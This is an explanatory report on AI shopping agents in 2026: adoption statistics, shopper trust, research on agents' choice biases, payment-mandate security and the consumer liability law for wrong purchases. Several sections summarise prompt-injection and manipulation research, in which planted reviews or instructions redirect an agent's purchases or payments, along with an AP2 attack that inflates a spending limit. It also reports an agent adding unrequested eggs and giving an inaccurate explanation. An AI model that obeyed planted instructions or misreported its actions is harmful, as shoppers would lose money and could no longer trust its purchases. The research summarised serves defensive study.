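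If agents' orders are larger, their share of orders must be lower than their share of money. Using Forter's two average order sizes, one dollar in 2,400 is about one order in 5,300. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a similar figure of about one order in 6,150. The calculation applies order sizes from one company's network to another's, so it is only a rough check on Manic's number. Agents could also have placed orders that neither company recognised. Store-page agents are the easiest to miss, and Forter found that they placed 80 per cent of agentic orders in the week of Black Friday.

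Other published shares are only upper limits. One figure attributed to Adyen is that agents account for under 0.5 per cent. Half a per cent of the $49 billion that Adyen processed over the weekend would be $245 million, about twelve times what Stripe recorded. But it is unclear whether the percentage covers that weekend, and whether it is a share of money or of orders. In June, Adyen's Karan Katyal had described the industry as barely above zero in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026).

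In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing business, Accenture Song, says agents made less than 1 per cent of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could reach 10 per cent next year. Reaching 10 per cent would take a tenfold rise from just under 1 per cent, but a rise of about 600-fold from one order in 6,150. Both starting points are less than 1 per cent, so her estimate is little help in judging the forecast.

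### A 197-fold rise from almost nothing

Forter's growth figure is compatible with the tiny shares because agents placed hardly any orders in 2025. A hypothetical retailer took a million orders last season, one of them from an agent. This season its agentic orders rise to 197 and its total orders grow by 19 per cent, the same rate as the value of all the orders Forter approved. Agents then account for 197 of 1.19 million orders, or about one in 6,000.

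Stripe's growth rate has a similar explanation. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reported that agents' spending had reached 115 times its 1 September level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. Dividing $1 billion by 115 and then by 365 gives a starting level of around $24,000 a day. The starting date also matters, because a week later Meta introduced Muse, a personal agent that pays through Stripe's Link wallet.

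Muse accounts for only part of Forter's figure. It placed about half of the agentic orders in the week of Black Friday, so combined orders from the other agents must still have grown roughly 90-fold.

AI can also influence a large share of sales while agents place almost no orders. Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025) reported that Salesforce attributed $3 billion of US Black Friday sales that year to AI and agents. That would be about a quarter of Adobe's $11.8 billion total for US online spending, in a season when agents bought almost nothing.

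### Whether shoppers will hand over payment

The case for rapid growth from here usually rests on four premises:

1. Shoppers already let AI help them choose.
2. People who trust AI to choose will come to trust it with payment.
3. Paying is enough of a chore to be worth handing over.
4. People who try it will do it again.

There is good evidence that shoppers use AI to choose what to buy. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports a National Retail Federation survey in which 59 per cent of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Plans are weaker evidence than behaviour, but Manic also put the share of Black Friday shoppers who used AI to choose at more than half.

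Far more people have used AI to shop than trust it to pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54 per cent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted generative AI to handle transactions. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, cited a Vogue Business survey without giving its sample size. Only 31 per cent of respondents were willing to leave their shopping to an agent, even one that knew their taste and past purchases, and 72 per cent would not share card details. If the respondents were readers of a fashion title, they may enjoy shopping more than most people and be less willing to delegate it.

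The wording of these questions also makes it hard to apply the answers to Google. "Handle transactions" could mean an agent that asks before each purchase or one that never asks, and many people would presumably accept only an agent that asks first. Someone who refuses to "share card details" with an AI might still approve a purchase through Google Pay, which already has the card and gives the agent a token instead. The surveys show widespread reluctance, but they probably overstate resistance to a purchase that ends with a familiar confirmation screen.

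Whether paying is a chore depends on the purchase. For a $25 shirt at a shop that has the customer's card on file, an agent saves a few taps. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director quoted by Landymore, thinks AI agents can solve shopping "but it's not really a problem to be solved". Agents could save more work on travel, since a family trip can mean entering the same passenger details for several bookings. Flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40 per cent of agents' spending at Stripe in early and mid-November, according to FinWave Japan. But retail reached 63 per cent on Black Friday, so people who already use agents evidently use them for ordinary goods too, at least when there are discounts.

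Of the people who bought through agents at Stripe over the weekend, 41 per cent were doing so for the first time, so most had done it before. Compared with the previous Friday, spending on Black Friday rose by 95 per cent, transactions by 71 per cent and users by 49 per cent, so the average user also bought more often. Part of the rise is due to Black Friday itself, when most shops sell more. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said that consumers who use agents "seem to be coming back". These consumers are also the people most inclined to like agents, so their habits are weak evidence about the 77 per cent who don't trust AI with transactions.

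Low use in November doesn't prove distrust either, because the services were new. Muse was less than three months old, and Google's agent had become able to pay just ten days before Black Friday, apparently only in the United States. A shortage of shops with special interfaces was probably not the main obstacle, because store-page agents don't need them. Those agents' share of agentic orders in Forter's network rose from 15 per cent in early September to 80 per cent in the week of Black Friday.

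Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth of agentic orders "definitely disappointing". Tedeschi was happy with the growth and pointed out that the technology was three months old. Both were judging agents that mostly still ask before buying. Muse, like Tasks, shows the total and waits for approval, so shoppers have had little chance to show whether they would let an agent pay without asking.

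## Errors and manipulation: whether the agent buys what the shopper meant

An agent can buy the wrong thing for three reasons. It may misread the request, for instance by ordering eggs that weren't on the shopper's list. It may understand the request but choose a product for a reason that doesn't matter to the shopper, such as its place in the top row of the page. Or a dishonest seller may plant text on a page to make the agent order something else, such as a three-pack of coffee instead of the single pack the shopper asked for.

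Security researchers call planted text of this kind prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the shopper's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, and can treat a sentence in a product review as an instruction.

### Experiments on product choice in 2025

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to measure what sways AI agents. Each page showed eight Amazon listings for one kind of product, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent had to pick one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly altering prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate the effect of a product's position from that of its quality.

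Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If position had no effect, each of eight identical products on a page would be chosen 12.5 per cent of the time. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

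Their figures also show how much more a seller could charge for a product in a better position. They gave each product a score that adds up the effects of its position, price, badges and other features. The agent's chance of picking a product is proportional to e raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row instead of the bottom adds 1.224 to the score, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The two effects cancel out if the price rises by a factor of e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, so a seller could move a $10 stapler from the bottom row to the top, raise the price to $21 and sell as many as before. The factor was about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

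An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9 per cent. The agents also sometimes missed the best of several otherwise identical products. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose one rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7 per cent of trials.

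Sellers could exploit these habits without lying. In another part of the study, a second AI model rewrote one product's description under instructions not to invent features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no measurable difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by 21.8 percentage points. Such gains may not last, because updates can change a model's preferences. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

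### Simulated markets

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 customer agents looked for Mexican meals or building contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customer agents searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid.

The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. The value was twice the average price of the goods if the purchase met every requirement, and zero if it missed any. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and outdoor seating, and the flautas cost $11 on average. Buying them for $10 scores 22 − 10 = 12 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and 0 − 10 = −10 if it doesn't.

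With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the customers' total score came close to the best possible when the researchers gave the agents the three best matches for each request. Scores were lower when the agents had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results lowered them further. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, the total score fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

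The order of search results made little difference to the stronger models, but the order in which offers arrived had a large effect. Agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices.

### What changed with newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the 2026 studies suggest that position now works mainly as a tie-breaker. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), where agents chose between headphones, every model almost always took the pair listed first when prices were equal. But for the models most sensitive to price, being listed first made up for a price difference of at most 3.2 per cent, so a $100 pair listed first would lose to an identical pair at $96. The figure was 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for two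 small models, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B.

Position also had little effect in two tests in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by no more than two percentage points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models and more in humans, so an agent may be less swayed by position than the shopper it replaces.

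Long lists are still a problem. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from as many as 160 options, and their answers clustered near the beginning of the list. The options were not products, but an agent searching a large catalogue could face lists that long.

Claims of popularity, such as "Sold 50k+ units", can also mislead agents. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, they lowered accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 points in every model tested. This may be a more serious weakness than position bias, because a seller can add such a claim to a listing but usually cannot control where the listing appears.

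### Requests that leave things out

Shoppers rarely state everything they need. In November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which the AI has to find out the rest by asking. It tests 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. Another AI agent plays the customer (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). In one task, a customer who wants a TV mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but does not volunteer the budget or the need for certain gaming features. The AI passes only if it uncovers every requirement and then buys a suitable product, or buys nothing if none fits.

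The models passed 57.2 per cent of attempts overall. Agents based on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best, at 82 per cent, followed by a Claude agent at 76 per cent. The best OpenAI agent scored 64 per cent. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest.

Models often failed tasks they had already passed. They succeeded on 57.2 per cent of individual attempts, but all three attempts at a task succeeded in only 34.2 per cent of cases. That figure would be about 19 per cent if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and 57.2 per cent if each model always repeated its result. The actual figure is between the two, which suggests that models could do some tasks reliably, while their results on many others varied by chance.

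About 54 per cent of the failed attempts, or 23 per cent of all attempts, still ended in a purchase. Not all of these purchases were of the wrong product, because an AI also failed if it bought a suitable TV without uncovering every requirement. Visa sells services meant to make agent payments more trustworthy, so it has some interest in showing that trust is a problem. The benchmark does not yet cover checkout and payment, which Visa plans to add.

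A vague request can lead an agent to buy the right product at a worse unit price. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight models in a simulated shop by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and the researchers attached an artificial cost to inspecting product details. Under those conditions, an agent might buy half a litre of soap for $4 without discovering that a full litre costs $6.

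Sometimes the shop leaves out information the agent needs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that correctly reads everything on a booking page and still cannot tell whether the stay fits the budget. The sensible course is then to ask the shopper or look elsewhere.

### Planted instructions

The simulated market also included dishonest businesses that invented awards or reviews, or put instructions to the customer's agent in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had some trouble with the most aggressive injected instructions. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and injected instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

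*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) tested attacks on a shopping agent that used the first version of AP2 and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Text planted in content the agent read changed its ranking of products in every attempt. Malicious instructions typed directly to the agent exposed data from other accounts in 20 per cent of cases. These rates come from one agent running a model that Google has since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often an attack on Gemini would succeed today.

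Counting every wrong purchase as a successful attack can also overstate the success rate, since an agent may buy the wrong product without being attacked. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark in which a planted review promotes another product, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the agent buys the promoted product. The coffee example comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition. In one recorded attempt, the agent ignored the planted text and kept to the single pack.

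There is less evidence from real shops. *UCP Playground at 1,000+ Agent Sessions* (Fisher, 2026) reports that agents resisted all six injection attempts in dedicated tests of shopping through UCP. Six attempts are too few to be reassuring, because an agent that gave in 30 per cent of the time would still have about a 12 per cent chance of resisting all six.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AP2's current version. It lists 48 threats, rates eight as high risk in at least one type of system, and demonstrates attacks that cover all eight. The ratings assume the operator has added no defences. The researchers built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

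In one demonstration, a shopper asks for a camera costing no more than $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. The shop supplies misleading terms about the amount it may need to charge. An earlier software change has weakened the agent's internal check, so the agent proposes a limit of $80 and does not restrict who may receive the money. The shopper sees no warning and approves. The shop then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid. The attack needs several weaknesses at once, but it does not require forging a signature or breaking the encryption.

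### A valid mandate for the wrong camera

The back-row concert tickets met every signed condition but were a poor choice. Even without an attacker, a purchase can also pass every check and be the wrong item. Suppose a shopper wants a camera that a child can use while snorkelling, for less than $50, by Friday. The agent finds one described as "water-resistant", meaning it survives splashes, but interprets this as working underwater. It puts the camera's product code in the open mandate, the shopper approves, and the agent places the order later.

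| Signed condition | The order | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| One item with this product code | One item with this product code | Pass |
| This shop as seller and payee | The same shop | Pass |
| No more than $50 | $48.60 with tax and delivery | Pass |
| Payment by Friday | Payment on Thursday | Pass |

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a camera to use while snorkelling, and the camera it buys stops working on the first dive. The shop sent what it advertised, and the payment companies correctly found that the order matched the mandate. The agent made the mistake when it turned "snorkelling" into a product code, before anyone signed the mandate. A shopper present at checkout could have made the same mistake, since a name, a picture and a price do not show how deep a camera can go.

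*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) finds the same gap in ACP. Neither protocol specifies what evidence a person needs to approve a purchase sensibly.

### Documented mistakes in 2026

Few reports describe a shopping agent buying the wrong thing for a real customer. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the clearest case. Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. The agent at first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent said it had added the eggs "without any reason".

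The agent's message mentioned "the cart you checked out", so Smith apparently completed the purchase himself without noticing the eggs. If so, this was not strictly an agentic order, and a human check missed an obvious error.

Persuasion can work on an AI agent without hidden text, as a case involving a seller's agent shows. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an agent that ran a small shop in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

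No public report from 2026 appears to describe planted text diverting a real shopper's purchase, or a wrong purchase by Gemini's Tasks mode. This is weak evidence of safety, because Tasks is new and shopping agents of any kind have placed few orders. Shoppers who get the wrong charger will also usually return it without telling a journalist, and those who overpay because of a planted review may never find out.

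### What each defence can stop

| Defence | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | An $80 camera when the limit is $50 | The wrong camera at $45 |
| Signed mandate | A change of product, price or shop after signing | A mistake or manipulation before signing |
| Confirmation before payment | A visible error, such as 72 eggs | Anything the screen does not show or the shopper overlooks |
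| Structured product data | Text hidden in a web page, or a misread menu | False or missing data, and the effect of list order |
| Merchant vetting | Fake shops and known fraudsters | Planted reviews at an honest shop |

A spending limit does not protect the shopper if the process that sets it is flawed, as the $80 camera showed. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and whether the mandate restricts who gets paid, and that it reject any maximum above the shopper's own limit. Under their design, a shop's text can be a source for the price but never a reason to raise the limit. These rules would have stopped the $80 purchase, but they would not help with the snorkelling camera.

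Confirmation helps most when the agent asks for it selectively, because shoppers who are asked about every detail may start to approve without reading. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a way to do this, in which a second, cheaper AI model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If the information does not settle the concern, the software lets the agent go no further than asking for confirmation. A general instruction not to bother the shopper cannot affect the second model's output, because the model never receives it. For the snorkelling camera, the second model should flag that "water-resistant" does not answer the question about diving, although it could make the same mistake as the first model.

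Structured data does not prevent every error or manipulation. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain list of product data in place of a web page, position and badges still affected the agents' choices. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. A product description can also contain planted text, whether it reaches the agent through a web page or through UCP.

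Fisher's tests show how much agentic checkout depends on the quality of shops' data. They cover more than 1,000 sessions with 16 models at 97 shops that support UCP, mostly between February and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest checkout rate, at 50.8 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 29 per cent. The gap between the best and worst shops was more than 60 percentage points, wider than the gap between any two models. Some shops identified sizes or colours by codes without readable labels, and others reported that a change to the cart had succeeded when it had failed. Either fault could lead even a careful agent to order the wrong item. The checkout rates do not measure whether the agents chose good products. Fisher also runs the testing service and so benefits if shops decide they need tests.

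Some errors attributed to a model are easy to fix. GPT-5.2 at first failed every product search at Shopify stores because it filled an optional field with a meaningless value. Once Fisher's software removed the value, every search worked.

Merchant vetting protects shoppers mainly from sellers who would never deliver. Google reviews shops before it allows native checkout, but a store-page agent can visit shops that don't have this approval. Vetting a shop also does not vet everyone who writes on its pages, such as customers who leave reviews. Aviv and colleagues point out that a mandate for a marketplace purchase may name only the marketplace, while an unnamed seller sets the terms and ships the goods. Checking the marketplace's identity then reveals nothing about that seller.

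## Consent and liability when an agent buys the wrong thing

The shopper whose snorkelling camera failed on its first dive has lost $48.60, although the shop and the payment companies did everything correctly. Who bears such a loss depends largely on whether the law treats the purchase as the shopper's own.

If a thief buys something with a stolen card number, the purchase is unauthorised and the bank has to refund most or all of the money. A shopper who orders a blue shirt and later wishes they had chosen green has authorised the purchase. If a shopper wants one shirt but types 11, contract law may let them cancel because they made a mistake, but the bank will still treat the payment as authorised because the shopper made it.

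An agent's purchase can fall between authorised and unauthorised. The shopper let the agent buy something and gave it the means to pay, but did not want this item. The US law firm FBT Gibbons calls this "misauthorized commerce" in *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong*. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* points out that US debit rules have no such middle category, so if a shopper asks for something cheap and the agent buys something expensive, the payment is either authorised or not.

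### US rules for debit and credit cards

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer doesn't benefit from it. But the definition, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave an "access device" to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make payments.

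Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, an access device can be a card, a PIN or any other means of starting a transfer. Under the same commentary, a consumer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed. The law firm Goodwin applies this reasoning to AI agents in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) and considers the position between shopper and bank "largely settled".

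How much a shopper loses can depend on whether the payment counts as authorised. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the consumer's loss to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it, and to $500 if they report it later. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can also lose whatever a prompt report would have saved. None of these caps applies to an authorised payment. If an agent spends $400 by debit card, the shopper may therefore lose at most $50 if the payment counts as unauthorised and is reported promptly, or the full $400 if it counts as authorised.

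Goodwin may be too confident. In late November, Colliander (2026) reported in *Bankerna* that no regulator or court had decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the consumer gave access. The copy of Regulation E that Lexaris publishes defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the payment was authorised, either because the agent is only a tool and the shopper made the payment, or because the "person" given access is the company that runs the agent. The shopper could reply that they gave nobody an access device, because their digital wallet supplied a token for a single purchase. If a court agreed, it would have to ask whether the agent had actual authority to buy the item, and a signed spending limit could show that it did not.

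Regulation E also requires banks to correct certain errors, including "incorrect" transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly take on the risk of agents' mistakes as a result. A bank would presumably answer that the transfer was correct because it sent the right amount to the right shop.

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. Authority can be actual, implied or apparent. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for the cardholder. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

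Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, if they write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. This right does not cover complaints about the quality of goods the shopper has accepted, so someone who uses the camera before complaining has a weaker case than someone who sends it back unopened. Regulation E gives debit card holders no equivalent right.

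### Whether there is a contract

Whether the shopper owes the shop anything is mostly a matter of state law; the payment rules do not decide it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms, so a shopper cannot escape the contract simply because software placed the order. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule, but only where the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

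Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must notify the other party promptly, return the goods as instructed, and not have used or benefited from them. This would help a person who typed 11 by mistake on a website with no confirmation page.

It fits AI shopping poorly because the software that makes the mistake is on the buyer's side. If the agent misreads "size 9", the shopper has made no error in dealing with the shop's system. And if the agent showed the order for approval, as Gemini's Tasks mode does, the shopper had a chance to correct it. The general law of mistake then applies. It rarely lets a buyer cancel unless the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, and a shop has no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for one pair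 of shoes.

### Rules in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to €50 if someone used their lost or stolen card, or the full amount if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has similar rules, with a limit of £35 instead of €50.

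PSD2 also allows refunds of some payments that the customer did authorise. If they agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount, and the shop charged more than they could reasonably have expected, they can ask for the money back within eight weeks. Legislators had hotels and car hire in mind, but the rule could also apply when an agent buys later at a price the shopper has not seen, though nobody appears to have tested this.

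Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so most wrong purchases would never raise questions of consent or liability. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, though the shopper may have to pay for the return. Exceptions include engraved goods, perishable food and concert tickets for a set date. Since 19 June 2026, EU sellers have also had to provide an online function for cancelling.

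The table compares the main rights.

| Payment | Most the shopper can lose if it is unauthorised | Main options if it is authorised but unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | $50 or $500, and more after 60 days without a report | The shop's return policy, or a dispute under card network rules |
| US credit card | $50 | The same, plus a dispute over goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
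| EU card | €50, or everything after gross negligence | Cancellation within 14 days, and possibly a refund of an unexpectedly high charge |
| UK card | £35, or everything after gross negligence | As in the EU, plus a claim against a credit card issuer if the seller broke the contract and the item cost over £100 and up to £30,000 |

European law also makes it harder for agents to pay. Banks must usually confirm a payer's identity with two factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Worldpay warns that these rules, as written, can block an agent's purchase. If a bank does not require this check, the customer generally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

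### Four purchases that go wrong

The outcome depends on both the card and what went wrong. The first three of the four cases below assume the shopper set conditions in advance and did not see the final order. In all four, the charge goes to the cardholder first.

#### The wrong size, within budget

Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on running shoes in size 9 and buys a $90 pair in size 8. The shop ships what the agent ordered. In the US, no general federal rule lets people return online purchases because they changed their minds, so the shopper depends on the shop's return policy. In Europe, the shopper can cancel the order and would probably lose only the return postage.

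An American with a credit card could also claim not to have accepted the shoes. Goodwin expects some shoppers who simply regret a purchase to make this claim. If the dispute succeeds, the shop pays for an error it did not make.

The shopper could try to recover any remaining loss from the agent's company, since the agent ignored a stated size. The agent's obligations are less clear when the shopper did not state a requirement. Goodwin's example is a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The passenger could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. No US statute settles this, so a court would have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

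#### A purchase above the limit

Suppose the agent spends $160 despite the $100 limit. If Goodwin is right, a shopper who paid by debit card is liable to the bank for the whole $160. A credit card holder could argue that the agent had no apparent authority, particularly if the shop had received a signed mandate showing the limit. In the EU or the UK, the shopper could argue that they never consented to this payment, or that the amount was unexpectedly high. They could also cancel the order.

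The shopper has a better claim against the agent's company here than over the shoes, because a $100 limit is unambiguous. If the wallet that supplied the payment token should have checked the limit, the wallet's provider may share the blame. But AP2 is a technical standard, and it is unclear whether a shopper could sue a company for failing to follow it.

#### A fraudulent listing

Suppose an agent pays $80 for a camera at a fake shop and nothing arrives. The bank may treat the payment as authorised because the agent made it for the shopper, even though the shop lied. A credit card holder can dispute the charge because the shop did not deliver the goods. A debit card holder can usually ask for a chargeback under the card network's rules. If the fake shop has disappeared, its payment processor or bank normally takes the loss. If the fraudsters then use the card details for more purchases,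 those payments are unauthorised and the liability caps apply.

A planted review at an honest shop is a harder case. The agent buys a real product, the shop delivers it as described, and the person who wrote the review may be impossible to find. The shopper is in much the same position as the one with the wrong shoes. It is unsettled whether planted text can cancel the permission the shopper gave the agent, and whether the agent's company should have to compensate the shopper because its software followed that text.

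#### A child with a parent's agent

Suppose a 12-year-old uses a parent's phone to tell an agent to buy a $150 headset, and enters a PIN to get past the confirmation screen. If the parent had let the child shop with the agent, the US debit rules would treat the child like a relative who overspends with a borrowed card. If the child took the phone without permission, the parent could argue that the payment was unauthorised, though the bank might reply that the parent made the payment possible by sharing the PIN. For a credit card, liability would depend on whether the parent's conduct gave the child apparent authority. In Europe, the bank might claim gross negligence, but the parent could avoid that argument by cancelling the order within 14 days.

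In the US, the easiest solution is again to return the headset. The parent might also have a claim against the company behind the agent. In 2014 Google agreed to refund at least $19 million to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over children's purchases inside Android apps. The settlement required Google to get the account holder's express, informed consent before billing for such purchases. But Google billed customers for those purchases itself, whereas in Universal Cart and Tasks the merchant charges the card. That difference could make a similar complaint against Google harder to win.

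### What Google, the card networks and the banks add

Google offers shoppers little redress for an agent's mistakes. Its help pages refer them to the merchant, and in its May announcement it promised them a record of their purchases but no reimbursement.

The card networks have their own rules for chargebacks. The issuer assigns each dispute a reason code, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence. If neither side concedes, the network decides the dispute. Shoppers often have about 120 days to start a dispute.

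These codes do not fit an agent's mistakes well. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* argues that they were not designed for a purchase that the customer authorised and the shop fulfilled correctly. If the shopper calls the shoes "not as described", the shop can show that it accurately described them as size 8. If the shopper calls the order fraud, the shop can point to the permission they gave the agent. Chargeflow considers merchants the most exposed because they lose the revenue and pay both fees and the cost of contesting the dispute. Both companies sell chargeback services to merchants, but Goodwin also expects merchants to bear these losses in practice. It adds that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the agent's company, while small ones often lack the bargaining power.

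Visa has added duties for companies that provide shopping agents. According to Goodwin, they must register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Compliance probably protects them from network fines, but a customer can still sue them for exceeding the permission given.

In the weeks before the holiday season, several large US banks changed their terms to put more of the risk on customers. Under Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Colliander reports that this applies even when the agent exceeds its authority. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must keep proof that they did so and show it to the bank on request. At Citi, customers also bear the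 loss if the AI tool is hacked or leaks their login details.

Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both make these terms subject to the law, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let customers waive its protections. Under Regulation E, a customer can notify the bank in person, by phone or in writing, so Wells Fargo may not be able to insist on further proof. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told an agent to stop and it continued anyway. Wells Fargo's terms do not clearly cover this case.

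The new terms mainly concern agents with access to online banking. A shopper who pays through Google Pay does not need to give Gemini a bank login, so these terms may not cover purchases in Tasks. But a bank could try to apply the same reasoning to a card token.

### What a shared record can settle

Google argues that AP2's mandates are "tamper-proof" and leave a permanent record, so if a shopper needs to return something, they and the merchant are "looking at the same record". This would help in many ordinary disputes, such as when a shop charges more than the price it offered. The record could also help an issuer reject a shopper's false claim that they never gave an agent permission to buy.

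But the parties can agree that the shopper set a limit of $100 and the agent spent $160, and still disagree about who should pay. On Goodwin's reading of Regulation E, exceeding the limit does not make the payment unauthorised, so a debit card holder would still be liable to the bank. The same record would be much more useful in a claim against the agent's company. In the shoe example, it would help only if the mandate included the size. If the agent had put the wrong product code in the mandate, the record could count against the shopper.

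Under a related safeguard in European law, PSD2, a record that someone used the payment instrument is not enough on its own for a bank to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A mandate contains more than that record, but if Google signed it for the shopper, a court might still want evidence of what the shopper saw and approved.

Banks may have no record of what the shopper authorised. A panel at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank can see what an agent spent without seeing that authorisation, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). AP2 could close this gap if issuers received and checked the mandates, but the card networks or legislators would still have to decide who pays when an order violates a mandate.

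### Regulators and consumer protection since May 2026

US states have been the most visible regulators on this issue. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, also wants AI developers to take responsibility. His bank has an interest in that outcome, but the argument has some merit because the developer is better able than the shopper or the bank to prevent the error.

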